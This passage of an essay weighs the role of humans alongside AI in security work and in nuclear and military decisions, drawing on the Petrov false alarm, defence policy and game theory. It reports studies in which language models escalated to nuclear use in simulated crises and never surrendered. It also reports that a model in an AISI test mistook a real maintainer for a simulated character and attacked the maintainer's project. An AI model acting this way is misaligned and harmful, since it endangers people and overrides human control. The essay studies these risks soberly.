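Responsibility is another of the essay's reasons. When a hospital's systems fail, a person or organisation has to answer to regulators and courts, however capable the AI was. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts wanted evidence for the AI's work before they signed each report, because they would bear the blame for a mistake.

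But legal responsibility can preserve a job without making it useful. If an approver has 30 seconds to judge an action and no means of checking it, a court can use the signature to assign blame, but the approval prevents no loss. The law could instead hold the hospital responsible for choosing and testing the system, or hold the system's supplier responsible for a defect. Those rules would give people a reason to work carefully where they can still make a difference. There is no settled answer to who should be responsible for an AI agent's actions. After the Hugging Face break-in, rud.is called it an open question whether "the model did it" could protect the people who had launched the test.

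### Independent mistakes

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still help if their mistakes differ from the AI's. If the AI misses 1% of attacks and a reviewer would miss 17% of those, the two together miss 0.17%. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports evidence for this from medicine. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed and tended to cancel out.

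Differences between reviewers are especially valuable in security because attackers look for shared weaknesses. If thousands of companies use the same AI defender, a criminal can buy a copy, practise until an attack gets past it and use that attack against all of them. A human reviewer with unusual habits is harder to practise against.

The benefit shrinks if the reviewer already knows the first verdict, as it does when two people approve the same payment. With the 46% miss rate from Bono's experiment, the pair would miss 0.46% of attacks instead of 0.17%. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* describes as reducing over-reliance. This would cost far too much for 10,000 alerts a day, but a bank might do it for the few that concern its payment system. A second AI from another developer could also make different mistakes from the first,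 at a lower price than a person, as long as the two had not learned the same mistakes from similar training data. The overlap has to be measured for each pair of systems, and a person is worth adding only if they still catch enough of what both systems miss.

### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage is a general reply from economists to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Even if AI is better at every task, people can still be useful at the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest.

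In an invented example, an AI system can triage 100 alerts or write 20 incident reports in an hour, while a person can triage four alerts or write two reports. Writing a report takes the AI as long as triaging five alerts, but takes the person only as long as triaging two. The person should therefore write reports. Two reports from the person save the AI six minutes, enough to triage ten more alerts, whereas the person could have triaged only four in that hour.

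The argument depends on AI time being scarce. If the organisation can buy another hour of AI time for £20, the six minutes the person frees are worth £2, and a person paid £40 an hour is obsolete at both tasks. If a shortage of computing power raises the price to £500 an hour, the same six minutes are worth £50 and the person is still worth employing. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person has something useful to do, but the work may not pay a living wage.

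The example is even less reassuring about oversight. The person in it has a job because writing reports saves the AI time, and may be unable to tell whether the AI's triage is correct. The security industry could employ more people than it does now to write reports, replace equipment and reassure customers, and still have nobody who could catch a serious mistake by the AI, because that requires some ability the AI lacks.

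Spafford uses history to argue for optimism in the CERIAS post *After the Buggy Whip*. New York had about 100,000 working horses in 1900 and retired its last horse-drawn streetcar in 1917, but transport grew and carriage-makers found other work. Similarly, cloud computing was supposed to let companies shed their IT staff, but most ended up needing different staff instead. Spafford expects AI to disrupt penetration testing first and to increase the need for security design, forensics and formal verification. This forecast is plausible for the next few years. But those who predict human obsolescence argue that people are now in a position closer to that of the horses, which did not find other work, than to that of the carriage-makers.

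### Security jobs in 2026

Employers still want security staff. A CERIAS post put the number of unfilled US cybersecurity jobs at about 514,000 in July, and incident response firms could not find enough investigators that autumn. The post also cites a survey of 600 human resources professionals whose companies had recently laid people off. Two-thirds of the employers that had cut jobs because of AI were already rehiring for those jobs, and 31% of those rehiring had spent more on rehiring than the cuts had saved. The survey, which covered all kinds of work, shows that many employers cut too early, but not whether the same cuts would succeed with better AI.

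The outlook is worse for beginners. According to *Cheap Competence, Hostile Frontier*, a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS found that 61% of organisations had cut what SANS called AI-related roles, with entry-level analysts hit hardest. rud.is also predicts fewer jobs that consist mainly of watching alerts and passing them on. IBM, however, plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States because it had automated the work that prepared junior staff for senior roles.

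Cutting those jobs could eventually remove the people able to supervise AI. Experienced analysts learned to recognise attacks by reading thousands of alerts. A company that stops training beginners saves money now, but the whole industry later shares the shortage of analysts. *Cheap Competence, Hostile Frontier* proposes that juniors learn by auditing the AI's triage for cases where it is confident and wrong, and by practising on simulated attacks. Auditing alone would not create many places for juniors. In the worked example, the filter reduces the daily work from more than 100 shifts to little more than one, so most beginners would have to learn on simulations, and somebody would have to pay them while they did.

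## Human control of nuclear and military decisions

A government cannot recall nuclear missiles it launches by mistake, whereas an automated system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's server can restart it an hour later. A mistaken launch could kill so many people that employing humans to help prevent one would be worthwhile even if they reduced the risk only slightly. It is hard to tell whether they do reduce it, because nuclear crises are rare and few records of them are complete.

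### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Oko used satellites to detect the heat of missile engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at its command centre near Moscow, was supposed to alert his superiors to any attack. A mistake was especially dangerous at the time because Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing all 269 people aboard.

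Petrov judged the warnings false. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so an attack with five missiles made little sense. Oko was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had detected nothing after several minutes, although this was weak evidence because the radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. No missiles arrived, and investigators later found that sunlight on high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits and the system registered it as launches.

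Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles can be written as a calculation. Let A be the chance of a real attack that night and F the chance of a false alarm. Let a be the chance that a real attack would show up as only five missiles, and f the chance that a false alarm would. Then

odds that the attack is real = (A × a) ÷ (F × f).

Suppose, using invented figures, that A is 1 in 10,000, F is 1 in 1,000, a is 1 in 100 and f is 1 in 2. The odds are then 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2%. Someone who ignored the number of missiles would put the odds at 1 to 10, or about 9%.

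Petrov used context that the warning system lacked, but the case does not show that only a person could have used it. A programmer could have built the same calculation into Oko, and engineers later corrected the fault by checking its reports against a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's general distrust of a new system is harder to replace, because it protected him against a fault that nobody had yet identified, though designers can also write software that allows for errors in its own sensors.

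Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm after deciding it was false. He recalled that they first praised him and later reprimanded him for failing to record the incident in the military diary. It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war. He did not control any missiles, and the leaders who did might have doubted the warning too. But Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB officer, thought the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov distrusted the Americans so deeply that a false report could have led to an attack.

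One correct judgement is also weak evidence of how often people get such decisions right. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night, but would have dismissed a real attack too.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

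On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and moved at the same time. The action did not have to match the announcement. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

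In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how far each model escalated.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching threats of strategic strikes | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

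The last column needs careful reading because it covers only three events, two of them accidental. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Those accidents still matter because a player who has already started a large nuclear campaign has little margin for error.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when they were losing. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

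GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It was usually restrained when there was no deadline, and lost all four of those games against other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. A tester who saw only the games without deadlines might have concluded that the model was safe. However, each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

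### What a game can show

The rules may explain some of this aggression. The game rewarded victory, and some scenarios presented the opportunity as one that might not come again. A player who launched on the final turn faced no aftermath, while a real leader would have to govern what was left. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

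People might also behave more aggressively in a game than in a real crisis, so judging the models requires a human comparison group playing by the same rules. Payne did not have one, but describes a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's framing strongly affected their choices. Rivera and colleagues had also found, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

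These findings count against replacing human leaders with the models tested, but those models are all now old. The studies also do not show whether a person working with AI would do better than AI alone. A better experiment would compare human players with an AI adviser, human players without one, and AI playing alone, all under the same rules.

The results are relevant even though the crises were simulated, because a model could mistake a real crisis for an exercise. In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 described a real software maintainer as a simulated character and attacked the maintainer's project.

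### What governments have promised

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). It was unclear whether talks or concrete action would follow, according to a Reuters report cited in Digital Watch Observatory's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions*.

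The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice that inform it. Petrov's job was to judge a warning, so a government could give that job to AI and still keep the promise. A president would then make the final decision, but might base it on a false report that nobody had questioned.

US policy on non-nuclear weapons does not require a person to approve every strike. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that, once activated, choose and attack targets without further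 human input. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what level of judgement is "appropriate" or who decides. Flexibility has some value, because a ship shooting down an incoming missile needs faster decisions than a drone searching for a person in a city. But a commander could call very little judgement appropriate. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not govern an AI agent that attacked an enemy's computers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, since this software may make the important choice before any drone takes off.

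On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it yearly after that. It also required commanders to remain accountable. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

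The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put limits into law through its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would require weapons to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that it would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. This would make part of the 2024 promise binding on the United States, but the draft does not specify what human judgement should involve. The bill was still before Congress in early December.

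The military has expanded its use of autonomous systems. On 30 September, the defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

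### Whether competition will remove people

The argument about speed in computer defence also applies to weapons. If one country's weapons react in seconds and its rival's need a person's approval, the rival may lose before that person decides. Both countries then have a reason to remove people from the decision, even if they would prefer to keep them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes this pressure on the United States to match its competitors, as well as growing calls from other states and campaign groups to regulate or ban autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 asserts that competitors already use autonomous technology with little concern for human oversight. It gives no evidence, but a government that believes this will feel the pressure whether or not it is true.

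An invented example shows when the argument holds. Two rival countries each decide whether to remove people from a military decision. A country that reacts faster than its rival gains 3 points, and the rival loses 3. If both are equally fast, neither gains. Each automated system also lowers both countries' scores by 2 points, because an accidental war would harm them both. The table shows one country's score when the speed advantage is worth 3 points and when it is worth 1.

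| Speed advantage and choice | Rival keeps people | Rival removes people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points: keep people | 0 | −5 |
| 3 points: remove people | +1 | −4 |
| 1 point: keep people | 0 | −3 |
| 1 point: remove people | −1 | −4 |

When speed is worth 3 points, each country does better by removing people, whatever its rival does, so both remove them and end up with −4 instead of 0. Each does better by keeping people if speed is worth only 1 point, again whatever its rival does. So the outcome depends on whether the advantage of speed is greater than the added risk of an accident.

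Governments can make speed less important in nuclear decisions by keeping forces that would survive an attack. Suppose a country has 400 warheads, all in fixed silos that an enemy could destroy within half an hour. Its leaders may feel they have to launch before they are sure an attack is real. If 100 of the warheads are on hidden submarines, the leaders can wait for proof and still retaliate. This works only if the submarines stay hidden and someone with the authority to order a launch survives and can communicate with them. If AI made submarines easier to find, the pressure to launch quickly would return.

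Agreements can help even when speed is valuable, since both countries in the example prefer 0 points to −4. But each could gain a point by cheating, and inspectors would struggle to detect it. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program gives the order, and a country could install new software after the inspectors left.

Even with more time to decide, a leader might deliberately give up control of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less chance to change their minds. But the same system would also be set to retaliate after a false alarm, removing the protection that Petrov may have provided.

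Competition gives militaries a much stronger reason to remove people from decisions about battlefield weapons than from decisions about nuclear retaliation. A ship under missile attack has only seconds to react and cannot gain time by hiding weapons elsewhere. People may soon add nothing to the decision to fire each interceptor, while remaining useful in deciding where to send the ship and when to switch the system on. With nuclear retaliation, an accident would do far more harm, and forces that can survive an attack can make it less risky to wait.

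### Skill and the right to decide

Making better military decisions than any general would not give an AI system the right to make them, just as a foreign government is not entitled to take over a country because it is more competent than the country's own. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" with authority, which excludes AI systems.

The definition could change, but there are good reasons for it. Commanders can face trial and voters can remove a government, but punishing an AI system would mean little. Some military decisions also have no correct answer that a test could measure. Better predictions would help a leader decide how many soldiers to risk to spare foreign civilians, or whether to defend an ally at the risk of losing a city, but they wouldn't settle either question.

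The right to decide is not worth an unlimited number of lives, though. If a machine were much less likely than humans to start an accidental war, insisting on human judgement could kill people for the sake of a principle. Many of the victims would be foreigners who had no vote on who controlled the weapons, and they might reasonably care more about the error rate than about who made the decision.

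Dividing the work between AI and people answers part of this objection. If AI proved better than people at assessing whether a launch had taken place, it could do that while an elected leader decided how to respond. A government can also authorise some automatic actions in advance, such as those of a ship's defences, because a captain can set limits and switch the system off. Advance authorisation is much harder to justify for nuclear retaliation, because nobody can foresee every crisis in which the order might apply, and switching the system off after a launch would be too late.

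A leader may also have the legal right to decide but little chance to use it. A president with six minutes to respond may simply accept an AI's recommendation, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike would give the president time to question the warning, such as by asking why a supposed first strike involved only five missiles.
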